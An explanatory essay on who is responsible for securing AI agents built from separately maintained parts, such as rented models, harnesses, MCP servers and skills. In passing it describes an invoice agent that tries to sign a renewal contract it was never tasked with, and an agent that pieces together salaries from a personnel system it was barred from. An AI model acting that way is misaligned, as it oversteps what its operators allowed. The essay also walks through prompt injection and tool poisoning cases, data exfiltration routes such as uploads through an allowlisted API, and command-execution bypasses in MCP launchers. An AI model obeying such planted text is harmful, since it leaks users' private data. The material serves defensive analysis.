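# Security responsibility in AI agents built from independently maintained components

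## How an agent is assembled from parts that different people maintain

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent as having at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools to act with. An organisation can build an agent without writing either one. It can rent the model from one company, take the scaffolding from an open-source project, connect tools that other firms or hobbyists maintain, and add written instructions from a public catalogue. Each of these parts is a component, and whoever writes and updates it is its maintainer, who can change it without changing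 the other parts.

Security responsibility for such an agent concerns who has to prevent, find and repair weaknesses in a system that no single party controls. The stakes are higher than with a chatbot because an agent acts through real accounts. Anthropic (2026), an AI laboratory, wrote in its reply to NIST's notice that manipulating an agent leads to a bad action rather than just a bad answer, as with a chatbot.

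### A support assistant and its five components

For example, a software firm might want an assistant to answer its customers' bug reports. The firm is the deployer, which means it chooses the components, connects them, and gives the agent access to data and accounts. It rents a model from an AI laboratory and runs it in an open-source harness, the software that manages prompts, formats the model's requests for tools, carries context (all the text the model has before it at a given step) from one step to the next, and keeps the loop going until the task is done. A vendor's issue-tracker server lets the assistant look up known bugs, and a volunteer's file server lets it read product manuals and the log files that customers attach. The firm also adds a skill, a package of written instructions for handling bug reports, which it found in a public registry.

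| Component | Who writes it | Where it runs | How a change arrives | Access it works with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The laboratory | The laboratory's computers | The laboratory changes what it serves | The firm's paid account; sees the whole context |
| Harness | An open-source project | The firm's computer | The firm installs a new release | An operating-system account, plus the keys and tokens for other components |
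| Issue-tracker server | The vendor | The vendor's computers | The vendor changes it at any time | A token for the firm's tracker account |
| File server | A volunteer | The firm's computer | The firm installs a new release | The harness's operating-system account |
| Skill | An author on the registry | In the model's context; any scripts on the firm's computer | The firm downloads a new copy | Whatever the agent already has |

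Both servers connect to the assistant through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and later gave to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recounts that before MCP, developers connected each tool to each agent ad hoc and duplicated one another's work. The standard spread fast. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits at the time of its July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That count includes automated and repeated installs, so it is a better measure of activity than of the number of users.

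The project's documentation, Model Context Protocol (2026), distinguishes three participants. The host is the application in which the agent runs; in the firm's case, this is the harness. A server is a program that offers tools or data. For each server, the host creates a client, which is software that communicates only with that server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent, and specifies that servers should not read the whole conversation or "see into" one another. The tracker vendor should therefore receive a few search terms and never the customer's letter, unless the model copies the letter into the search terms. However, Bühler and colleagues point out that MCP defines messages and roles but leaves enforcement to the application and its engineers.

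A server may be local or remote, and the two carry nearly opposite risks. The host starts a local server as a process on its own machine and exchanges messages with it directly. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes local servers as downloaded programs and advises clients to warn users that they run with the client's own privileges. The volunteer's program can therefore open any file that the harness can open, whatever its description promises, unless the firm confines it. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, typically for many customers at once, and cannot reach the firm's disk. Its operator, however, can alter its behaviour on any afternoon after the firm has approved it. Anthropic considers remote tools the more acute case for this reason, since a local tool stays at a version that the user can inspect. (That holds only if the firm really does keep to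 one version; some launch commands fetch the newest release every time.)

### One request, from the customer's message to the reply

Before any customer writes, the harness requests a list of tools from each server. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs the tool accepts. The harness merges the vendor's and the volunteer's lists into one catalogue for the model, and also loads the skill's name and description. By this point, three outside parties have supplied text to the model.

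A customer now reports that exports have failed since Tuesday, and attaches a log. The harness combines her message with the firm's instructions and the catalogue, and sends everything to the laboratory's model using the firm's account. Her message is the first text in the context from someone who did not help build the agent.

The model produces only text, so the harness carries out every action, such as searching or opening a file. Here the request matches the skill's description, so the skill's full instructions enter the context. They might tell the model to search the tracker, read the log, then reply with a workaround and note the new report on the existing issue. The firm's engineers may have read those instructions only once, when they downloaded them.

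Following them, the model outputs a structured request that names the tracker's search tool and supplies "export failure" as the query. The harness intercepts the request and passes it to the right client, which sends it to the vendor's server with a token. MCP recommends that applications obtain such tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets account holders authorize a program to act for them without sharing a password. MCP servers must refuse tokens that were not issued specifically for them, because a server that forwards such a token to another service can cause that service to log the wrong identity. The vendor's code runs the search and returns the matching issues, which all go into the model's context. Engineers at the firm wrote some of those issues, and if the tracker takes public reports, strangers wrote others.

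Next the model requests the customer's log file. The volunteer's code opens it on the firm's own computer, without using a token, and the harness adds its contents to the context. Bühler and colleagues describe this process as a loop in which the harness sends the context to the model, runs whatever tool the model requests, appends the result and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, or when the harness stops it after too long a wait or too many calls.

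In the last pass, the model drafts the reply and requests that it be posted as a comment on the issue. The tracker will record the firm's account as the author, although the laboratory's model wrote the comment while following a skill written by a stranger, after reading a customer's file.

The two servers and the skill extend the assistant in different ways. A tool is a function whose description and result the model receives, while its code runs elsewhere, where the firm can in principle isolate it. A skill is mostly prose that the model reads and follows. The Agent Skills project, which publishes the format, defines a skill as a folder with one required file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and reference material. Only a short description loads at the start. The full text loads when a task calls for it, and any scripts run after that. The firm can't isolate the prose as a process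 or restrict it through an account of its own, because it works through whatever access the agent already has. The distinction between tools and skills will blur, since Model Context Protocol has an optional extension that lets servers deliver skills too, so a single remote vendor could supply both the function and the instructions for using it.

### Prompt injection, and why a tool carries two risks

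The firm's instructions, the tool descriptions, the skill, the strangers' issues and the customer's log all reach the model as a single stretch of text, which makes prompt injection possible. In this attack, someone places instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent treats them as orders. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the instructions in a web page, a document or a tool's output for the agent to read, rather than sending them to the agent directly. According to Anthropic, the user never sees the malicious text and the agent has no reliable way to tell it from legitimate content.

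A support desk is a good target for this attack because its job is to read what strangers send. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) construct a case in which a customer's ticket says that, to debug the problem, the agent must collect all the logs it can reach, compress them and upload them to an address the attacker controls. The agent may treat this instruction as part of handling the ticket, or it may ignore it, depending partly on how the model was trained. The damage depends on what else the agent can do. An agent with no upload tool cannot carry out this particular instruction, but if it can post to a public tracker, it has another way to publish a file.

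Injected text can also come from a component's own maintainer, or from someone who has taken over the maintainer's account. According to Anthropic, such a tool is dangerous in two ways: it executes code, and it returns content directly into the context on which the model bases its next step. The risk from code is familiar, and Model Context Protocol (2025) advises implementers to treat tools as arbitrary code execution, meaning that they might do anything. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a Google Maps server with innocent descriptions whose code replaces Google's address with an attacker's, a change that someone can find by reading the code carefully.

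Harmful instructions leave no such trace in the code, so a scanner for malicious code won't detect them. In what researchers call tool poisoning, the attacker puts these instructions in the tool's description, for example by telling the model to read a confidential file before every call. Containment also helps only partly. If the firm cuts the volunteer's file server off from the internet, the server's code can no longer send files out, but a sentence in its output can still lead the model to paste a file into a tracker comment, using a tool the firm approved and a token the firm issued.

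It is harder to say how often any of this happens outside the laboratory. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that its list of threats came from its own research and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system), not from observed incidents. But Errico and colleagues had already reported a real case of malicious code elsewhere in the industry, an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that silently copied every outgoing email to attackers. The real system they name for injected instructions is Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which hidden prompts could extract sensitive data.

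### The same job in an integrated product

The firm could instead replace its five components with a support agent whose main components one vendor builds, runs and updates. Copilot is an example of this kind of integrated product. A customer's request would take much the same route, from message to search to file to reply, but the firm would no longer depend on the volunteer or the skill's author, or use their text and code. When the vendor rewords a tool description, it can test the new wording with the model and harness that will use it, which no single party in the assembled version is in a position to do. The firm would have one contract and one vendor to complain to, but it would lose the ability to read the code or replace a component it distrusts.

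The customer's log and issues filed by strangers still come from outside an integrated product. The Copilot flaw is evidence that a single vendor's control over the components does not remove prompt injection, though that vendor can change any of them in response. An integrated product can also become partly an assembled one. Anthropic keeps a reviewed directory of connectors for its own products, for example, but users can make those products partly assembled by attaching connectors from outside the directory.

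### What cloud computing settled, and where agents strain it

When firms began to rent servers in other companies' data centres, the industry divided security between provider and customer under a scheme known as shared responsibility. In the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the provider is responsible for everything from the physical building up to the virtualisation layer, the software that keeps the customers on one machine apart. The customer is responsible for updating and patching the operating system inside its rented machine, for its applications, and for configuring the firewall that AWS supplies. AWS's *Shared responsibility* gives the usual shorthand, security "of" the cloud for the provider and security "in" the cloud for the customer.

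The scheme works largely because responsibility is divided along a technical barrier. A customer that neglects its web server puts its own data at risk but doesn't weaken the virtualisation layer beneath. The support assistant has no equivalent barrier inside the context, so text from one maintainer's component can change how the model uses another's. Bühler and colleagues describe a "puppet attack", in which a poisoned description in one server causes the model to misuse a second, harmless server, even though the second server's maintainer has made no mistake. For instance, the model might use the second server to fetch a web address chosen by the attacker.

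There are also more parties. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes a typical MCP deployment as more than an interaction between a user and an application. It may include a host, several clients and servers, the services that issue tokens, and the databases and internal systems behind them. AWS and its customer at least have a contract, but the volunteer and the skill's author have probably never heard of the firm.

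Even a complete list of who secures which component would leave out how the agent will behave and who connects its components. A reviewer can work out what ordinary software will do by studying its fixed code before release, but Errico and colleagues argue that nobody can determine an agent's exact sequence of tool calls beforehand, because it depends on the task and on the data the agent encounters. The division of responsibility used in cloud computing also assumes a customer who knows how to patch an operating system, while the person connecting an agent's components may not be an engineer. Errico and colleagues give the example of a product manager who links a data warehouse, two issue trackers, email and the support system for everyday convenience.

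Changes to components also complicate the division of responsibility, though less obviously. Cloud providers constantly change their infrastructure too, but the interfaces to it are meant to behave as before. In MCP, the wording of a tool's description is part of the interface, so rewording it can change the model's behaviour. The protocol's designers want servers and clients to evolve independently. A server can notify clients when its tool list changes, but only if it supports the notice and the client has subscribed, and Model Context Protocol describes delivery as best effort.

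The cloud scheme might still be extended. AWS tells customers that their duties vary with the services they use, and a division of responsibility that has worked between two parties could conceivably work among six, the firm and its five maintainers. But little of the groundwork has been done. In January 2026, NIST was still asking what documentation the developers of models and other components could pass downstream to help the providers of agent systems manage their risks.

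Suppose a customer's log file contains an instruction that leads the assistant to copy another customer's data from the firm's disk into a public issue. The laboratory's model followed the instruction. The harness relayed the calls, the volunteer's server opened a file it had permission to open, and the vendor's server published what it received. The skill had directed the model to comment on the issue, and the firm had connected all five components. Most of these parties could have done something to prevent the leak, and most could show that their own component worked as written. Which of them should have had the duty to prevent it, and which had the knowledge and control to do so?

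## The view that whoever deploys the agent should secure it

On one view, the software firm should have prevented the leak because it chose and connected the five components. The volunteer who wrote the file server did not know that it would run beside a public issue tracker, and the laboratory did not know that the disk held other customers' logs. The firm could have known both facts and kept those logs where the agent couldn't read them.

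The plainest statement of this view is in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security managers. OpenAI writes that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome", and distinguishes between what an agent can access and what its task allows. Its example is an invoice agent that notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, so every component permits the payment. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody gave the agent the job of doing. Neither the payment service nor the model's developer can detect this. Anthropic, itself a model developer, concedes the same point. It told NIST that there is a limit to how well a model can recognise a harmful action, because the harm often depends on circumstances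 that the model cannot see.

### Why the deployer's limits hold when the model fails

Knowing the task would not help the deployer much without effective control, but Anthropic argues in its March 2026 filing to NIST that the deployer has that control. The filing separates an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can call, the harness, and the environment, meaning the machine or container in which the agent runs, with its limits on files and network connections. Most security testing checks whether an injected instruction can fool the model, which Anthropic thinks is the wrong way to judge how much damage could result. A model might obey the same injected instruction in two deployments, one in a sandbox (a closed-off space on a computer) with a few narrow tools, the other with access to the whole disk and a store of passwords. Anthropic points out that the failure would be the same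 in both, but the consequences would differ.

The support firm cannot retrain the laboratory's model, but it can run the harness under an account that can open only one folder, issue a tracker token that cannot post in public, and block connections to unknown addresses. These limits are deterministic, so the operating system or the tracker rejects a forbidden request every time, however persuasive the text that led the model to make it. Anthropic also advises deployers to isolate sessions from one another, which for the support firm would mean clearing one customer's log from the context before the next customer writes. How much protection a deployer needs depends on what the agent can reach, and an agent confined to a scratch folder needs less than one that can alter live systems.

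OpenAI gives deployers a way to measure the result, an agent's "maximum completed effect", which is the most serious thing the agent can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. For the support assistant, that is a public comment containing another customer's data. The firm deploying the assistant can work this out from the tools and tokens it has given it, without predicting how the model will behave.

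A month after the filing, Anthropic restated its framework on its own site in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). It kept the same four layers and repeated that circumstances matter, since an agent on a laptop inside a company network can reach different data, with different stakes, than it could on a personal phone. But Anthropic now places a broader emphasis on choices by every party, because a well-trained model can still fail through a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. It asks customers to think carefully about the tools, data, permissions and environments they give an agent, since its own safeguards are no guarantee.

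The technical half of this argument, that limits belong outside the model, has wide support. Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, reviewed more than 80 replies to NIST and found that least privilege, isolation and controls on the running agent made up the most recommended set of measures. Several respondents wanted at least one deterministic control outside the model. NIST's summary, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, records broad agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. But this support doesn't settle who should build the limits, since a harness maintainer could ship its software with strict limits on by default, or a vendor could impose them on everyone. The case for the deployer also depends on the claim that only the deployer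 knows where the limits should go.

### How the Frontier Model Forum divides the work

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June 2026. The brief calls agent security a shared responsibility and distinguishes five kinds of party. The table lists each party's responsibilities according to the brief, along with the nearest match in the support example.

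| Party | In the support example | Its work |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The laboratory | Anticipate how deployers are likely to use the model; assess general risks and benefits; help others add safeguards; keep improving defences against prompt injection, corrupted memory and misuse of tools |
| Deployers | The firm | Sandbox the agent; apply least privilege; monitor for unusual behaviour; check inputs and outputs; keep audit logs where appropriate |
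| Tooling and harness providers | The open-source project, the tracker vendor, the volunteer | None stated; the brief only defines them |
| Third parties | Shops and websites that an agent visits | Possibly detect how much authority an agent has |
| Users | The firm's support staff | Decide what to use the agent for; understand the risks; grant and revoke permissions |

Only deployers get a list of established measures that they could put in place now. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers' defences against prompt injection are still maturing.

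The empty row for tooling and harness providers is harder to explain. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum calls the harness a natural control point for monitoring, logging and enforcement because the agent's actions pass through it. The Forum also lists compromised tools among the main routes of attack, and wants guidance to match the layers each party directly controls. On that principle, the open-source project and the volunteer should have their own duties. If they have none, the firm has to secure their components.

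OpenAI, Anthropic and the Forum's other members, who make this argument, sell models, and a rule that makes the deployer responsible suits them. That does not make them wrong, and an independent programmer had reached much the same conclusion a year earlier.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to send them the private data. Each capability can come from a component that works as its maintainer intended.

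Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of these flaws, usually by closing the route by which data left. He argues that vendors can no longer protect people who mix tools from different sources, as MCP encourages them to do. A single server can also provide every capability the theft requires. GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues filed by an attacker, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed changes to code) that exposed what it had found. It is also easy to overlook ways for data to leave, since a request to load an image can carry stolen text in the image's web address.

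Meta turned the warning into a design rule. Under its *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent may have no more than two of three properties in one session: it [A] processes untrustworthy inputs, [B] has access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously, and at a minimum a person or another reliable check must approve its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's outside communication because it includes changes such as deleting a record, so the rule covers sabotage as well as data theft.

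### What the support assistant would lose

The support assistant has all three properties. It reads customers' messages, it can open any file that the harness can open, and it posts comments on a tracker that outsiders can read. To follow the rule, the firm has to remove one of these properties.

The support desk's agent cannot do its job without reading untrusted content, because customers write that content. Meta describes an internal coding agent that filters everything it reads by author, but this works because trusted colleagues write most of what that agent needs.

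The firm could instead remove the private data by restricting the file server to a folder holding the product manuals and the current customer's log, and limiting the tracker token to public issues. The assistant could still answer a customer at three in the morning without waking anyone. However, it couldn't compare her log with another customer's log that shows the same fault, or read the engineers' internal notes, which may contain the workaround. Her own log might also contain passwords or names, and a stranger could post a public issue instructing the assistant to paste that log into a comment. The firm would therefore also have to remove secrets from the log or ensure that only she receives the reply.

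The assistant could instead keep its access to files and lose the ability to post. It would read the log, the internal notes and the old issues, then draft a reply for an employee to check and send. Customers would have to wait until someone was at work, and the employee would have to keep reading the drafts carefully, although people who approve many requests tend to stop doing so. On a strict reading of Meta's rule, the assistant could not add a note about the new report to a private issue, because that changes state. Willison's version would allow the note if no outsider could see it.

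Even a draft can leak data when someone opens it. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it could send data to an outside address. The support firm would therefore need to show drafts as plain text.

Meta also allows an agent to move between configurations during a session. The assistant could search the public web for the error message, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opened the internal notes. This would recover some of the research, but the session would still end in a draft. A careful support desk would probably accept that, since the assistant could still do most of the reading and writing. But the desk would lose the autonomy that may have been its reason for building an agent. The Frontier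 Model Forum acknowledges this drawback and leaves deployers to weigh it.

Better models might make the sacrifice unnecessary. According to Wallsten and Lam, some respondents to NIST cited attacks that adapt to a defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. But by August 2026, according to Willison, Anthropic was reporting that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three recent Claude models. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code, its coding agent, in a mode where software rather than a person approves most actions.

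The two results are not directly comparable. The 720 attempts came from 72 scenarios, while a real attacker can keep inventing new ones. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that he doubted any version of the mode could stop. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some model files before running the tests, which looks normal, but the program that downloads them is malicious. If the agent had no access to valuable data, though, the program would find little to steal. Stronger models make the deployer's limits matter less often, but they would still matter in a case like this.

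### The inventory a deployer needs

A deployer can't apply these limits to agents and tools it doesn't know it has. OpenAI recommends keeping an inventory that records each agent's accountable owner and business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. It also recommends listing every approved tool with its expected effect and the agents allowed to use it.

The inventory of agents depends on a list of the parts inside each one. Software companies already use a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, so that when someone finds a flaw in a library, its users can look up which of their programs contain it. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), a report that came out of a workshop of industrial and academic researchers, proposes a similar agent bill of materials. It suggests that such a list could help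 to track vulnerabilities, establish where models and data came from, and audit permissions and settings.

The support firm could easily record the release number and a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of a file's exact contents) for the harness and the file server, and a hash for its copy of the skill. It could record only the address and the date of approval for the remote tracker server. The model entry would be a product name. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents*, by a co-author of the workshop report, calls the lack of a common system of model identifiers an obstacle. Without one, two companies may not be able to tell whether their lists refer to the same model.

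Nichols and colleagues argue that, besides better names, a bill of materials needs a way to version whole agents, which nobody had yet built. Each part has its own version scheme, a small change to a model's internal parameters can greatly change its behaviour, and an agent's memory alters how it acts over time. Two agents with identical bills of materials could therefore behave differently after a month of work. The proposed remedy is to record whatever can stay fixed, such as source code and settings, and to add standard behavioural tests that show when an agent is no longer the same. Researchers also had yet to work out which entries would serve which security goal.

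In August 2026, OpenAI recommended the bill of materials as one part of an agent's identity and pointed to a generator project from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. But a generator cannot fill in what a remote vendor does not disclose. Even a complete list would omit the connections between components. The support firm could know the exact version of all five components and still not notice that one can open a file and another can send it out.

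### Who is at fault when two layers meet

Anthropic's four layers help identify who can change what, but they are much less useful for deciding who is at fault when every layer works as intended and the result is harmful. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent that is barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries by combining budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The agent had permission to read every document, the storage tool returned what it requested, the environment enforced its settings, and the model reasoned well. Anthropic describes this kind of case as a failure in which nothing malfunctioned, and asks NIST to develop terms for it.

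Even a boundary of the kind a deployer would set can fail in this way. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of approved domains. Willison reports that the security company Prompt Armor found Anthropic's own API on the list. Injected text could make the agent upload the user's files to that API with the attacker's access key, and the attacker could then collect them. The list and the upload service both worked as intended, since the API was an approved domain and the key was valid. Anthropic controlled both and could change either, but in an agent assembled from independent components, the deployer might control the list and somebody else the service.

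The boundaries between the layers are also unclear. In March, Anthropic described the harness as the wrapper that manages prompts and runs the loop. In April, it described the harness as the instructions and guardrails under which the model works, such as a rule never to submit expenses without the user's confirmation. An open-source project wrote the support assistant's loop, and the firm wrote many of its instructions. If the loop and the instructions interact badly, tracing the fault to "the harness" doesn't show which party is responsible.

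Defenders of the view reasonably reply that whoever joined the parts is responsible for the junction between them. OpenAI tells deployers to review each capability both alone and in combination, and to treat tests of combinations as first-class security tests. It singles out access to sensitive data paired with a way to send messages outside, and a command line paired with unrestricted internet access. The support firm could have planted an instruction in a test log and checked whether a private file reached the tracker. It could also have prevented the leak without settling whose fault it was, because a block on public posting works whether the trouble began in the model, the skill or the file server.

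For an agent of this size, the reply is convincing because five components make only ten pairs. Thirty tools would make 435 pairs, and longer sequences would add more combinations. The deployer can use the trifecta to reduce this work by classifying each tool by the three properties and looking for sessions that contain all of them. This works only while the classifications remain accurate. OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and wants deployers to block the new ability until someone reviews it. It also concedes that deployers may be unable to inspect parts of the infrastructure, in which case they have to ask the provider for evidence.

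Being responsible for the outcome is also different from being at fault for the cause or being able to fix it. The firm must answer to its customers for the leaked file, and it could have prevented the leak. But suppose the leak began because the harness merges tool descriptions in a way that lets one server's text redirect another server's tools. The firm can disconnect a server, and every other deployer of the harness can discover the problem separately and do the same, but only the harness's maintainers can fix it for all of them at once.

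## The view that protocol and library maintainers should make the defaults safe

The support firm's harness connects to MCP servers using code from the official libraries, as do many other harnesses, so a fix in those libraries can reach more deployers than a fix in one harness. People who want the libraries' maintainers to act usually ask for software that is secure by default, meaning that it is safe as shipped and becomes less safe only if a developer deliberately changes it.

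The case rests mostly on how many code repositories depend on this code, which is more than 32,000 according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a security blog. If the developers of 95% of them spotted a given weakness and handled it correctly, 1,600 repositories would still have it, and an attacker could search for those. A safer library would also protect developers who never learn of the problem.

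The MCP project already works this way when it accepts that something is a flaw. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, maintainers who receive a report about one official library check whether the others have the same problem, so they can release the fixes together. The maintainers and their critics disagree about which behaviour counts as a flaw.

### The dispute over how MCP starts local servers

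A harness starts a local server by running a command, such as "python" followed by the name of the server's file. The two programs then exchange messages through stdio (standard input and output), the text channel that an operating system provides between a program and whatever started it. MCP's official libraries accept the command as text and run it. At the support firm, an engineer types the command into a settings file once. If an application lets someone less trusted supply the command, that person can run any program with the application's access.

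In April 2026, OX Security, a company that sells software-security tools, reported that many applications did this. Its researchers had started with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add local servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any command a user entered ran on the machine, even when it didn't start an MCP server and the application returned an error. The researchers first suspected an adapter from LangChain, which maintains a popular framework for building agents, and then traced the behaviour to the official MCP library beneath it.

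The company then found the same weakness in other products. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways an attacker could supply the command.

| How the attacker supplies a command | Examples | What the application's developers had done beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Enters it in a form for adding servers | LangFlow, GPT Researcher, LiteLLM | Required a login, in some products |
| Passes it through the arguments of a permitted program | Flowise, Upsonic | Restricted commands to a short list |
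| Plants text that makes a coding tool edit its own MCP settings | Windsurf | Nothing that made the user confirm the edit |
| Requests a local server that the interface does not offer | DocsGPT, Letta | Left the option out of the interface |

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports more than 30 disclosures to software makers and at least ten CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws), rated high or critical in severity. The researchers also ran commands on six live services, which is strong evidence that attackers could exploit the weakness in practice.

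The figures for its reach are less certain. OX gives 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. According to the blog flyingpenguin, the researchers found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and the 200,000 is an estimate. The blog also gives 73 million downloads for the official Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another MCP library. These add up to roughly OX's 150 million, but FastMCP builds on the official library, so the total probably counts some installations twice.

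### Why the maintainers called the behaviour expected

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic replied that running the command is an explicit part of how local servers work and that the design represents "a secure default". In another reply, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic rejected the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain answered that an application's author has to check input from untrusted sources, and FastMCP's maintainers replied that the MCP specification calls for starting a process. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the only word Anthropic itself put on the record was "expected". Anthropic's longer explanations reached the public through OX.

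In Anthropic's defence, a launcher has to run programs, and a local MCP server can be a Python script, a container, or a compiled program with any name. Programming languages' own functions for starting programs also accept any command, and few people would call that a flaw in the language. Model Context Protocol's documentation recommends stdio to authors of local servers because it limits access to the client, whereas other programs on the machine may be able to reach a server that listens on a network port. Anthropic may have meant this by a secure default, but it concerns the channel between two programs, and OX's complaint was about the command that starts one of them.

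The maintainers also have a point that an application's developers know where its input comes from. The text that reaches the library doesn't show whether an engineer wrote it in a settings file or a stranger typed it into a web form. The same reasoning supports making the deployer set the limits.

Anthropic's argument from user permission covers fewer cases. It applies to coding tools such as Cursor, where a person has to accept a change to the settings file, but not to LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, any visitor to a LangFlow installation could obtain a session token and add a server without logging in and without approval from whoever ran the installation.

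Some makers rejected OX Security's reports on different grounds, saying they run users' code in a sandbox that keeps customers from reaching one another's data. OX agrees that the sandbox protects this data, but replies that an intruder could still mine cryptocurrency on the machine or route traffic through it.

### What the project changed, and what it left alone

After OX's first report, Anthropic updated its security policy to advise caution with MCP adapters, especially those that use stdio. ITPro reports that the update made developers responsible for securing their own code. Anthropic did not adopt OX's proposed changes to the libraries.

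By July 2026, the MCP project's policy set out the boundary in more detail. The official libraries do not protect either side of a stdio connection from the other, because a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". According to the project, the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", and anyone who runs a local server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves.

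The Model Context Protocol's best-practice guidance gives most of the concrete duties to client developers. If a client lets users add a local server with one click, it must show the exact command in full, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for approval. The guidance also recommends that clients highlight suspicious commands and run local servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges. Doing all of this would greatly reduce the damage that OX's attacks could do. But the library will start a server without these safeguards, so a developer who never reads the guidance gets none of the protection. Security company Cantina's *MCP stdio code execution risk* quotes the official Python code, in which the launch command is an ordinary text field.

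In August 2026, Model Context Protocol's guidance still described stdio as "not inherently vulnerable", but warned about designs in which a separate proxy service starts the servers. The default could still change. The project lists the isolation of stdio processes as a subject shared by its security group and the group responsible for transports.

OX replied to the maintainers that "developers are not security engineers". Its researchers told ITPro that nobody can expect tens of thousands of implementers to each find and fix the same weakness in libraries they have reason to trust.

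### Whether the people downstream do the work

That answer depends on an empirical claim about application makers and deployers, and much of the evidence comes from OX Security's own investigation. In its April statement, OX listed three of ten CVEs as patched and six only as reported. The developers of the remaining product, Upsonic, had added a warning. The count of three may be too high. OX's advisory names a fixed release for LiteLLM but lists all versions of Bisheng as affected. DocsGPT's developers had repaired their own website, but the advisory still listed their latest release as vulnerable.

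LangFlow had a large company behind it, but its maintainers took more than nine weeks to directly acknowledge OX Security's report of the flaw. OX Security sent the report on 11 January, tried repeatedly to reach them, and got a direct reply on 18 March.

Many of the same products also lacked authentication. In five of the ten CVEs, anyone who could reach the interface could run commands without logging in. Bisheng required an account but let anyone open one.

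Deployers added to the exposure. LangFlow's developers designed it to run locally, but OX used Shodan to find more than 915 installations open to the internet. Some were probably abandoned experiments with nothing worth stealing. Flyingpenguin, which otherwise sides with OX, acknowledges the objection that putting a local tool on the public internet is a mistake in configuration, not in the protocol. Requiring a login by default would still have protected many of these deployers, but LangFlow's maintainers would have to add it, not MCP's.

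Flowise is harder to reconcile with Anthropic and LangChain's position, because its developers had done roughly what the two companies recommend, permitting only certain commands and stripping out special characters. OX bypassed both measures in a single step by passing its own command as an argument to a permitted program.

Other researchers had also been reporting the same kind of flaw in individual products. OX Security lists five such CVEs from 2025 and 2026, including one in Cursor and one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. The flaw in MCP Inspector makes it hard to blame the problem on careless outside developers who should have read the documentation.

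These figures don't show what share of MCP applications handle launch commands properly, however, because OX went looking for vulnerable products and listed the ones it broke into. Its patch counts cover ten products on the day it published. The figures do support a narrower claim, that separate teams keep making the same mistake and often take a long time to fix it. That may be enough for the argument about defaults, since changing a library helps most when a mistake recurs.

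### Approval by habit

Anthropic's defence also relies on a person reading each permission prompt and refusing when something is wrong. But people tend to stop reading these prompts after approving many harmless ones, which is called approval fatigue. A coding agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, nearly always to do something its user wants. The user learns that accepting is the quickest way to finish the job, and then approves a dangerous request as quickly as the rest.

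OX's work on coding tools suggests that even an attentive user may have little information for judging a change to a tool's MCP settings. Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot all required at least one user interaction before changing these settings, but OX found that users could allow the edit without knowing what it contained or what it was for. By the makers' standards, this was not a vulnerability because the user had explicitly permitted the change. Windsurf required no interaction, and it was the only one of these tools for which OX obtained a CVE.

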